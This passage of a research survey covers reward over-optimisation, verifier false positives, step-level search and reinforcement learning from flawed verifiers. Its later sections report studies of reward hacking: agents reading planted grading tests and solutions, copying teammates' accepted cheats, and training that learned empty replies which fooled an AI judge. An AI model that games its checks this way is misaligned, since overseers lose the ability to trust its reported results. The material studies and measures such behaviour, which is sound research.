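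This supports the earlier finding that more data allows more useful search, and makes it more precise. It is weaker evidence about the decline after the peak, because Aouad and colleagues fitted only the peak's height. Their theoretical limit levels off when the data runs out, which is compatible with either a plateau or a decline. They also used the gold scores to find each peak, which a developer with only a proxy could not do.

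Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, provide more evidence of a decline, this time from training models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories. At each step, a judge compared two new stories by the model, and training made the preferred one more probable relative to the other. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others wrote out their reasoning first. A larger gold judge, with 32 billion parameters and trained on Reddit votes, rated the results on an Elo scale like the one used in chess.

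From its highest point to the end of training, the gold rating fell by an average of 60 points with the immediate judges and 130 points with the reasoning judges. On the usual Elo scale, the highest-rated version would beat the final one in about 59% and 68% of comparisons, respectively. Part of the decline is a winner's curse. The highest of about 47 noisy ratings tends to be too high, so even a flat curve would seem to fall from its peak. This effect can hardly explain the largest declines, such as the fall from 803 to 501 in one run with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge.

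The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of story pairs, but the immediate judges produced a higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Training against a version of a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy also gave better results than training against its most accurate version, a later one with 82.3%. These results count against the idea that judges with equal accuracy on held-out comparisons are equally robust. The reasoning itself may not be responsible for the difference between the two kinds of judge, because they were also trained differently. The gold judge is again an imperfect standard, since 94% of the stories at the peak in one setting began with the same line.

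Policy size also seemed to matter more than in the earlier work. With a reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at around step 130, the 4-billion-parameter model at around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of training. Raychev and colleagues measured training in steps, while Gao and colleagues used KL divergence. Both results could be right if larger models move further in each step.

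Some other recent curves show no fall, and at least one shows no visible rise. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), an AI judge picked the best of N generated images. Accuracy over all 398 prompts was still rising at N = 32, and on the hard prompts it rose until about N = 120 and then stayed flat. It peaked earlier only on prompts involving new objects, at N = 20, and had fallen just 0.6 points by N = 32. Thirty-two candidates use only 2.5 nats, so the search may have stopped before the peak.

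*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a reinforcement learning run on legal questions in which accuracy fell while the proxy reward rose. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions was 50% after 15 steps, 44% after 30 and 33% after 45. On a set of 320 questions, the model had gone from right to wrong on 141 and from wrong to right on 4 by the end of training. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

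Over-optimisation therefore persists with newer models, and results from them confirm that useful search depends on the quality and quantity of the scorer's training data. But no one has tested the exact best-of-N formula as strictly at high KL since 2022, and true quality often, but not always, falls within the range of N that people use.

### A robot choosing among actions

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking by applying best-of-N to a simulated robot arm. At each decision, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements proposed N short sequences of actions. A physics simulator predicted each sequence's outcome and scored it, weighting safety and task progress equally. The robot carried out the highest-scoring sequence, then repeated the process.

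The researchers deliberately added errors to the simulator that did the scoring. In one version, they added random noise to the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres along each axis. In the second, the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, and in the third, it responded too strongly. They ran each of 60 cases ten times per version and counted an attempt as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule.

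| Scorer | Safe completions, N = 1 | Safe completions, N = 75 | Attempts with a violation, N = 1 | Attempts with a violation, N = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty (three versions pooled) | 43.8% | 47.0% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| Perfect | 43.8% | 49.8% | 10.3% | 4.5% |

Over all the cases, searching with a faulty scorer was still better than not searching. It achieved about half of the possible gain in safe completions but only a fifth of the possible reduction in violations.

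Some groups of tasks did get worse. In the hardest tasks involving simulated human hands, when the scorer's simulation made the arm respond too strongly, safe completions fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a soda can handover task with noisy object positions, safe completions fell from 50% at N = 5 to 10% at N = 75.

Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, because they showed the effect, so we can't use them to estimate how often a larger search does harm. The soda figures are five successes out of ten and one out of ten. With 60 cases and three kinds of error, there are 180 such curves, and some would fall by chance. The result for the human-hand tasks is more reliable, because safe completions still fell from 77% to 64% with 18 repetitions per case. But the average predicted reward also fell there, so this differs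 from the usual pattern, in which the proxy reward rises while true quality declines.

A count over 40 of the cases, covering the two easier difficulty levels, gives better evidence that the search exploited the scorer's errors. The researchers took decisions for which they had saved all 75 candidates and selected the most promising action among those the noisy scorer predicted to be safe. The selected action broke a safety rule in 95 decisions when they used only the first 5 candidates, and in 161 when they used all 75.

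## What happens when the verifier only accepts or rejects?

When the verifier is a test suite or a yes/no judge, the usual procedure is to draw N candidates and submit one that it accepts, or nothing if it rejects them all. Drawing more candidates raises the chance that at least one passes, but not the chance that a passing candidate is correct.

### The success formula

Suppose a model solves a task with probability p on each draw. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability τ, the true positive rate, and a wrong answer with probability f, the false positive rate. Each draw then gives an answer that is both correct and accepted with probability

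a = τp,

and an accepted answer of either kind with probability

s = a + f(1 − p).

The verifier rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)^N. If it accepts at least one, the submitted answer is correct with probability a/s. Therefore

P(success) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

Iyengar (2026) proves this in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* for a system that chooses at random among accepted candidates, assuming draws on the same task are independent. The formula also holds for a system that stops at the first accepted answer, so drawing more after that uses more compute with no benefit.

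As N grows, the success rate approaches the precision ceiling, a/s, which is the fraction of accepted candidates that are correct. Coverage, the probability that at least one candidate is correct, is 1 − (1 − p)^N and approaches 100%. Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of correct candidates (τ = 0.95) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05). The ceiling is 0.19/0.23, or 83%, on a task with p = 0.2, but 0.019/0.068, or 28%, on a task with p = 0.02. With 100 draws on the harder task, coverage is 87%, but the system submits a correct answer only 28% of the time and a wrong one 72% of the time.

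The reason is easier to see in odds:

odds that an accepted answer is correct = p/(1 − p) × τ/f.

Here τ/f is 19, so acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 19 on every task. If one answer in five is correct, an accepted answer has about an 83% chance of being correct, but if one in fifty is, the chance is only about 28%.

| False positive rate (τ = 0.95) | Ceiling at p = 0.2 | Ceiling at p = 0.02 | Ceiling at p = 0.002 |
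|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83% | 28% | 4% |
| 1% | 96% | 66% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 95% | 66% |

On hard tasks, when the verifier's false positive rate f is about as large as the solve rate p, roughly half the accepted answers are wrong. A useful verifier therefore needs f to be well below p.

Rejecting correct answers does less damage than accepting wrong ones. If f is zero, as it nearly is for a proof checker, the ceiling is 100% for any τ above zero, and halving τ roughly doubles the number of draws needed. If f is above zero, halving τ also halves the odds that an accepted answer is correct, which lowers the ceiling from 28% to 16% in the example with p = 0.02.

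A trial with a small N can easily miss the ceiling. Iyengar proves that false positives reduce the success rate by at most N × f(1 − p), compared with a verifier that has the same τ and no false positives. At f = 0.1% and N = 10, the loss is at most one percentage point, so the verifier looks almost perfect.

### Hard tasks in practice

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studies a budget of attempts shared by many problems. A problem leaves the pool once the verifier accepts an answer, correct or not. If the verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate of f = 5%, a problem the model can never solve has a 56% chance of leaving with a wrong answer within 16 attempts.

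Bae replayed stored answers by Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, to 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, which the model solved 1.3% of the time on average. The test compared a strategy that favoured problems a related model had solved often with a baseline that took unsolved problems in turn. With an error-free verifier, the strategy solved 11.1 percentage points more of the problems than the baseline. That advantage fell to 6.7 points at a false positive rate of 2%, and to 0.6 points at 5%. When the verifier instead rejected 20% of correct answers, the advantage was 12.1 points, so these errors did no visible harm.

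Bae simulated those errors, but also tested real reward models as accept/reject verifiers. The test used problems that Llama-3.1-8B solved less than 30% of the time. It averaged two attempts per problem, with the acceptance threshold set to let through 5% of wrong answers. On the problems from MATH500, a subset of MATH, the best reward model led to correct submissions on 12.6% of problems and wrong ones on 7.2%. A perfect verifier would have led to correct submissions on 25.6%.

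On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same reward model led to correct submissions on 0.8% of the hard questions and wrong submissions on 7.9%. It accepted 5% of wrong answers but only 3% of correct ones. About 9% of the submitted answers were correct, compared with 12% of answers before filtering, so using this verifier lowered accuracy.

### When wrong answers carry a cost

So far, a wrong submission has counted the same as no submission. Often it is worse, as when a program with a hidden bug goes into use. Suppose a correct submission is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and no submission is worth 0. For a single task,

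mean payoff = (a − c·f(1 − p))/s × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

N appears only in the second factor, which is positive and rises with N, so changing N never changes the sign of the payoff. If the task is worth one attempt, it is worth trying until something passes, and otherwise it isn't worth attempting. It is worth attempting when the ceiling is above c/(1 + c), which is 50% when a false positive loses as much as a success gains, and 80% when it loses four times as much.

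A decline appears only when the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.01, with the same verifier as before and c = 1.

| N | Payoff, p = 0.5 | Payoff, p = 0.01 | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.04 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.68 | −0.08 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.84 | −0.15 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.90 | −0.31 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 0.90 | −0.57 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.90 | −0.68 | 0.11 |

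After four draws, more draws add little to the payoff on easy tasks. A fifth draw raises the payoff on an easy task by 0.028 but lowers it on a hard one by 0.031, so the mean payoff starts to fall. As the number of draws grows, the mean settles at about 0.11.

This is over-optimisation if the payoff is the true reward. From N = 4 onwards, the share of tasks with an accepted answer rises from 58% to 100%, but the payoff falls by two-thirds. The share with a wrong submission rises from 11% to 44%. The share solved also rises, from 46% to 56%, so a benchmark that counts only solved tasks would show steady improvement.

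A fifth draw isn't worth making, even though draws are independent, because four rejections are evidence that the task is hard. The probability that the task is easy starts at 50% and falls to 13% after three rejections and 7% after four. The expected value of another draw is 0.02 at 13% and slightly negative at 7%.

### Resampling code until the tests pass

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured both the ceiling and the harm from false positives on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The original unit tests served as the verifier. The much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which were not used in the search, determined whether a program counted as correct. One false positive was a program that was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into integers. It passed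 because the original tests contained only integers.

They used at least 200 solutions per problem from each model on HumanEval+ (1,000 from Cohere's Command Light) and 50 per problem on MBPP+. From these they estimated each model's accuracy with unlimited attempts, which is the precision ceiling averaged over problems. Weaker models had lower ceilings, and for many of them the ceiling was below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy, so they could not catch up by resampling against those tests, however many attempts they made.

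The size of the effect depends on how often the tests pass incorrect solutions. Fewer than 90% of the passing solutions were correct on 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, and these problems account for most of the gap between weak and strong models. The ceilings are uncertain for the weakest models because the main estimates leave out problems on which a model had no passing solution, and Command Light still had many of these after 1,000 attempts. Stroebl and colleagues give an upper bound by assuming that any passing solutions to these problems would all be correct, and a lower bound by assuming that they would all be incorrect.

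They then calculated the net benefit of up to 200 attempts per problem, with no penalty for computation and a penalty for each false positive of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the benefit of a correct solution. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts. The best number was often below 10, but not always. False positives increased much more slowly with N for the Code Llama and Command models than for Llama-3.1-70B, so at low penalties their best number of attempts was much higher. The researchers found no intuitive explanation for the difference.

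Most problems were either easy or hard for a given model, as in the two-task example. Stroebl and colleagues also analyse a model with two kinds of task, using values based on Llama 3.1 8B. The solve rate is 0.87 for 58% of tasks and 0.13 for the rest, and the verifier accepts every correct answer and a quarter of wrong ones. The best N is 3 if the penalty for a false positive is 0.7, 2 if the penalty is 1, and 1 if it is 2.

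### High coverage, low success

Selection can also fall far short of coverage when there is no separate verifier. Using 10,000 stored answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Iyengar shows that coverage on 128 MATH problems reaches 98%, while majority voting stays near 43%. Majority voting submits the most common final answer, so if a wrong answer is more common than the correct one, drawing more answers makes the wrong choice more likely.

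The same data show why average solve rates are a poor guide to coverage. The model's average solve rate was 27%. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage, but measured coverage was 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Mixing in a second model, Gemma-7B, raised coverage by only 1.6 points because it tended to fail on the same problems. If the two models' failures had been independent, the gain would have been 5 points.

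Developers therefore have to decide how to divide a budget among drawing more answers, using different models and checking answers more carefully. Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, chooses the division using a pilot sample, typically 8 to 64 answers per task, with correctness labels and the verifier's verdicts. It estimates how solve rates and verifier errors vary across tasks, predicts the success of each plan and picks the best. Iyengar calibrated SPLIT on half the tasks in each dataset and tested it on the other half.

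In every setting, at least one version of SPLIT came within about 0.8 percentage points of the best plan in hindsight, and the smallest gap was within 0.02 points. Each fixed rule that Iyengar tested fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. Always using the strongest model lost about 12 points on MATH, because the small budgets were too small for even one answer from the 70-billion-parameter model. SPLIT sampled three answers from the 8-billion-parameter model instead.

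That large margin comes from a simulated verifier. With real tests on CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, SPLIT beat always using the strongest model by only 0.32 points, which could be chance. Results also depend on the version of SPLIT. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, a version that assumed the same true positive rate for all tasks and did not link verifier errors to difficulty lost 2.36 points, and one that let both error rates vary with the task lost 0.33. All versions need a pilot that resembles the tasks and models in use.

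The software repairs also show that the right strictness depends on N. With one attempt per repair, requiring the verifier's approval lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. The formula predicts this drop, because success at N = 1 is τp, which can't exceed p. SPLIT used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

### Choosing the top-scored candidate

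If the verifier has an underlying score, the system can use best-of-N instead of a threshold, and the ceiling then depends on how often the very highest-scoring answers are correct. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that the top-scored repair beat the best fixed threshold by 4.4 points at N = 16. On MATH-500, choosing by a score that combines many reward models and judges gave 86% to 93% accuracy, compared with about 81% when choosing among answers that judges accepted. On GPQA, choosing by the same score gave only about 43% accuracy, below the 46% to 49% from a single call to a randomly chosen judge.

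*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains such differences with the verifier's ROC curve, which plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. Very strict thresholds lie near the origin, where both rates are close to zero. The paper proves that best-of-N and sampling until an answer clears a threshold approach the same accuracy, the first as N grows and the second as the threshold tightens. This limit is the precision ceiling with τ/f replaced by the slope of the curve at the origin. If a rare wrong answer outscores everything else, as in the earlier example of a badly overrated output, the slope and the ceiling are both zero.

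They also prove that when answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N accuracy on a task can fall as N grows only if the curve is not concave. This means that some group of higher-scoring answers is correct less often than a group of lower-scoring ones. Cobbe and colleagues saw accuracy fall beyond 400 candidates, which suggests that their verifier misranked answers in this way on at least some problems.

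We can learn little about the curve near the origin from small searches. On one GSM8K problem, Dorner and colleagues found that different verifiers gave almost identical best-of-N accuracy up to N = 3 and then diverged. Across the whole GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few samples, but their results differed more as the number of samples grew. Iyengar had a related difficulty predicting the results of top-score selection on software repairs. Replacing the measured upper tail of the scores with the tail of a normal distribution turned an overestimate at N = 16 into an underestimate of 7 points.

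### Are stronger models' false positives more common?

Stroebl and colleagues and Iyengar use the term "false positive rate" for different quantities, although Iyengar calls the second result a replication of the first. Stroebl and colleagues measured P(wrong | accepted), the share of accepted code that is wrong, and found that it is higher for weaker models. Iyengar measured P(accepted | wrong), which is f, and found that it is higher for stronger models. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of wrong solutions from Vicuna-7B and 31% of those from GPT-4o, and across 17 models f rose almost perfectly in line with ability.

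Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(wrong | accepted) = f(1 − p) / (τp + f(1 − p)).

Suppose a weak model solves 10% of tasks, a strong one solves 90%, and the tests accept every correct solution. These solve rates are invented, but the false positive rates come from Iyengar.

| Out of 1,000 solutions | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, all accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong | 900 | 100 |
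| Wrong and accepted | 13.5 (1.5% of 900) | 31 (31% of 100) |
| Share of accepted solutions that are wrong | 12% | 3% |

The strong model's wrong solutions are 21 times as likely to pass, but it produces so few of them that its accepted solutions are still more reliable, so both findings can be true. The 2026 paper *Mining or Synthesis?* uses the same rule to prove that accepted answers become more reliable as the solve rate rises, but it holds f fixed. If f rises faster than the odds of a correct answer, accepted answers become less reliable.

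An AI judge's false positive rate, f, can rise steeply when the answers come from a stronger model. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's answers without a reference answer. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 83% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. If τ, the share of correct answers accepted, stays the same, the odds that a generated answer is correct must rise 2.6-fold to keep accepted answers as reliable as before, for example from a solve rate of 50% to one of 72%.

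Weaker models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, which are easier to catch. Stronger models' mistakes tended to be part of a consistent argument. Filtering can therefore let a weaker model catch up with a somewhat stronger one. With GPT-4o as the judge on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 points before filtering and by 2.5 points after it. Zhou and colleagues compared two models of moderate ability, so this result doesn't contradict the finding that resampling can't make a weak model match a much stronger one.

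Hard problems also lower τ. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, reports that a judge without reference answers rejected 49% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The earlier table uses the same τ for every task, so its ceilings are too high for judges like this one.

Unlike a fixed test suite, a verifier that outputs scores has an adjustable threshold, and adjusting it may stop the verifier from accepting stronger models' wrong answers more often. Iyengar compared answers from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on MATH-500. At a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 reward models favored the larger model's wrong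 answers, which is what chance would give.

A false positive rate measured on one model's answers may not hold for another model's, or for the same model after more training. *Checking the Checkers* notes that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. These rates may understate how many exploitable false positives a model finds during reinforcement learning, but the review found no direct measurement of this.

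## Does it matter how the search is done?

Best-of-N can only find answers that the base model already produces by chance, and finding one that the scorer overrates on one prompt doesn't make such answers more likely on the next. Other kinds of search can reach scoring errors that best-of-N would almost never find. Some apply the scorer many times within a single answer, and some train the model to repeat whatever the scorer accepted. An AI agent with access to files and programs can also look for the grader itself.

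### Scoring every step

In step-level beam search, a language model writes several possible first steps of a solution. A scorer rates them, the system keeps the best few, and the model writes several continuations of each. This repeats until the solutions are complete. Discarding low-rated starts early saves computation, but the search can't recover a good start that the scorer underrated.

Step-level search can also move much further from the base model than best-of-N does for the same amount of generated text. By the usual formula, picking the best of 8 continuations moves up to 1.2 nats, and these distances add up across steps. Over 20 steps the total can reach 24 nats, which best-of-N would need nearly 80 billion candidates to match. The step-level search generates only about as much text as eight complete solutions. The scorer may therefore be scoring text that the base model would almost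 never produce.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, ran an early study of such searches with Google's PaLM 2 on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. They first tried a step-level scorer trained on human labels of GPT-4's solutions, but even best-of-N easily exploited it. They suspected that PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from GPT-4's, so they trained a new scorer on how often PaLM 2 succeeded when completing solutions from intermediate steps. They then sorted the problems into five difficulty groups and chose the best search settings for each. At some budgets, this nearly matched best-of-N while using a quarter of the computation. Extra search helped very little on the hardest problems.

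In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with the same number of independent samples, using two 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and MATH. They guided the search with either a scorer that estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer or one that judged whether each step was correct. Search did better with one finished solution per problem, but with 32, independent sampling had higher coverage for both models, both scorers and both benchmarks.

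The table shows the coverage of beam search minus that of independent sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath on MATH problems.

| Difficulty | Success-estimating scorer, 1 solution | Success-estimating scorer, 32 solutions | Step-judging scorer, 1 solution | Step-judging scorer, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
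| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, none in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search can do better than independent sampling when each produces one solution, but worse when each produces many. Suppose a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time. A single unguided sample then succeeds 12% of the time. If a scorer raises the success rate to 98% per step, a single guided path succeeds 67% of the time. But 32 independent unguided samples include at least one correct solution 98% of the time. Thirty-two guided paths can match that only if they fail independently, and they often fail together because paths that survive repeated pruning tend to share their early steps.

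Yu and colleagues' comparison favored search by having the model write eight continuations for every path the search kept. But it also favored sampling, because it measured coverage, while a system usually has to pick one answer. The advantage of sampling therefore matters most when a nearly perfect final check, such as a proof checker, is available.

In 77% to 89% of the failed searches examined, the model had written a promising partial solution at some step, but the scorer had ranked every promising one too low to survive. Replacing the rule that kept the top 8 of 64 candidates with a random draw weighted by score helped. On MATH, the most random version kept at least one promising candidate 6.1 percentage points more often, and on level-5 problems that the scorer had not trained on, the gain was 11.2 points. The scores are estimated probabilities, so they lie between 0 and 1, and in this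 version a candidate scored 1 was only about 10% more likely to be drawn than one scored 0. A nearly random choice therefore did better than the scorer's ranking, probably because the top eight candidates were often closely related.

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, turn this into a selection rule. The rule keeps the set of partial solutions with the highest total score after subtracting a penalty for similarity, on the theory that similar solutions share the same scoring errors. For a pair, the penalty is 2B if the solutions are identical and 1.41B if they are unrelated, where B reflects how unreliable the scorer seems. A pair of near-copies therefore needs a total score about 0.59B higher than an unrelated pair's to be kept. This rule improved on ordinary step-level search by 17% to 35% on average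 and gave the best results in 14 of 16 settings.

A wider beam also creates more chances for scoring errors at each step. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, kept k partial solutions and extended each in k ways, so the scorer chose among k² candidates. They tested widths of 1 to 4 on 5,975 questions with three models. With a trained step-level scorer, going from k = 1 to k = 4 raised accuracy by 8.9 points for Mistral, 6.2 for Llama and 3.4 for Qwen. When they used each model's own confidence in its text as the score, accuracy fell by 5.4 points for Llama and 3.9 for Mistral, and barely changed for Qwen. Llama's decline could be chance, because its result at k = 4 had a standard error of 3.4 points, but the difference between the two scorers is much clearer.

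Their theory sets a maximum useful number of candidates:

n = 1 + e^(Δ²/2σ²),

where Δ is the quality lead of a correct candidate over the wrong ones and σ is the standard deviation of the scoring noise. Beyond this number, the highest-scoring wrong candidate is expected to outscore the only correct one. That doesn't make the search harmful, though, because with independent normal noise a higher score is still a good sign, as in the earlier normal model. If Δ = σ, the formula gives 2.6 candidates. With one correct candidate among 16, picking the highest score still finds it 26% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. If the declines are real, they need another explanation, such as a confidence score that systematically favours fluent mistakes.

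### Learning from false positives

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, best-of-N and reinforcement learning looked much alike when plotted against proxy reward. But only reinforcement learning can transfer an exploit from one prompt to another.

GRPO, a common training method, samples a group of answers to each question. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative one less probable. Suppose a verifier accepts three of eight answers, and one of the three is wrong. The five rejected answers get an advantage of −0.77, and all three accepted answers get +1.29, so training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the two correct ones. On a harder question, where a false positive is the only one of eight answers accepted, its advantage is +2.65.

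Training can tolerate many errors if they are random. Correct answers still receive higher rewards on average than incorrect ones as long as the true positive rate τ is larger than the false positive rate f. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) cites a theoretical analysis by Rad and colleagues in which the direction of learning depends only on the sign of τ − f. It also cites experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which up to 15% added noise lowered accuracy by less than two points.

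Systematic errors are more dangerous because the model can learn to cause them. Suppose the model can either attempt the problem, which passes the verifier a fraction h of the time, or use an exploit that always passes. At first, it uses the exploit in 1 of every 10,000 answers. If each round of training multiplies a strategy's probability by e^(0.1 × its average reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, the odds of the exploit grow by a factor of e^(0.1 × (1 − h)) per round.

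| Share of honest attempts that pass | Rounds until the model uses the exploit half the time |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1,842 |
| 50% | 184 |
| 10% | 102 |

The exploit spreads fastest where honest attempts rarely pass. This sketch ignores improvement in honest attempts, which would slow the spread. It also assumes that the model finds the exploit early, but a run that draws 1,000 answers per round would find it after about ten rounds on average. A low average error rate at the start gives little protection, as with the rare overrated output in best-of-N.

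*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed in this way. An AI judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each of the model's answers with a reference answer and rewarded those it marked correct. The model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. They introduced a solution without giving one, and the judge consistently accepted them.

Zhao and colleagues then gave several judges ten kinds of empty reply. On a varied set of factual and common-sense questions, Llama 3 70B accepted 66% of these replies on average, Qwen2.5-72B 51% and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted fewer than 1%, though they accepted more on some other question sets. A base model asked to solve a problem would rarely produce an empty reply, so a best-of-N search, or a test of the judge on ordinary answers, could easily miss this weakness.

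### Are the errors in a training group independent?

GRPO's defenders often argue that averaging over a group reduces the effect of any one verifier error. That works only if the errors are largely independent. Xin examined 24,998 groups of eight answers from a small Qwen model to mathematics problems, graded by rule-based checkers. The correlation between errors in the same group was 0.53. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight answers then carry as much information about the errors as

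8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

independent ones.

The correlation was close to zero for answers with units or percent signs, 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. This may be because checkers struggle with certain forms of answer and all eight answers to a question tend to take the same form. Difficulty could also produce a correlation, because if checkers make many errors on some questions and few on others, errors will cluster by question even when they are independent within each one. Xin acknowledges this but doesn't separate the two explanations. Xin also doesn't explain how errors were identified for this calculation, which did not use the paper's human labels. The 0.53 figure is therefore weak evidence about verifier errors in particular.

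Theories that assume random noise may not hold when a verifier's errors are systematic. If a verifier accepts 5% of wrong answers at random, the chance that it accepts all of eight wrong answers is about 1 in 26 billion. If its mistake depends on the form of the answer and all eight have that form, the chance is 5%. In that extreme case, GRPO learns nothing from the group, because every advantage is zero. The harm comes when only some answers in the group have the form that the verifier wrongly accepts, since training then favours that form. Xin cites experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which systematic errors made training stall or collapse, depending on the pattern of errors and not on their overall rate.

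### Agents that can find the grader

AI agents that work in a computer terminal can read files, run programs and reason about how someone will check their work. Such checks are often easy to defeat. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit in which three frontier models were told to cheat on 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks. They succeeded on 22% of the tasks, and on 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark.

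*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) measures how often agents cheat without being asked. In each of the 89 tasks in a revised version of Terminal Bench, Roth and colleagues put the reference solution and the grading tests in a folder the agent could reach, and recorded any access to those files. This makes detection reliable without a judge, but it misses every other kind of cheating. It also counts agents as cheating if they opened the files but didn't use them.

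They ran five agents with five levels of instruction. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No instruction | Avoid any vulnerability | Avoid a possible information leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
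| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The first column is the hardest to interpret, because a note in the folder described its contents but did not forbid agents to read them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. Roth and colleagues consider the second column the most realistic, because developers can tell an agent not to cheat but usually don't know which loopholes exist. That general instruction roughly halved the rate for four of the models, but Gemini's rate went up. Naming the forbidden files worked much better, but a developer who knows exactly where a leak is could remove it.

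Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, but they didn't usually wait until they were stuck. When agents given the general instruction opened the files, half of them first did so in the first quarter of the run.

An exploit can also spread between agents without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six frontier models, in teams that shared a record of their members' submissions. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected. The effect carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again,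 compared with 32% of those that had seen only an empty record.

### Does capability raise or lower cheating?

Some of the strongest models now cheat the least. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly and includes, for example, an agent that freed up disk space by deleting a file another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and says that OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates.

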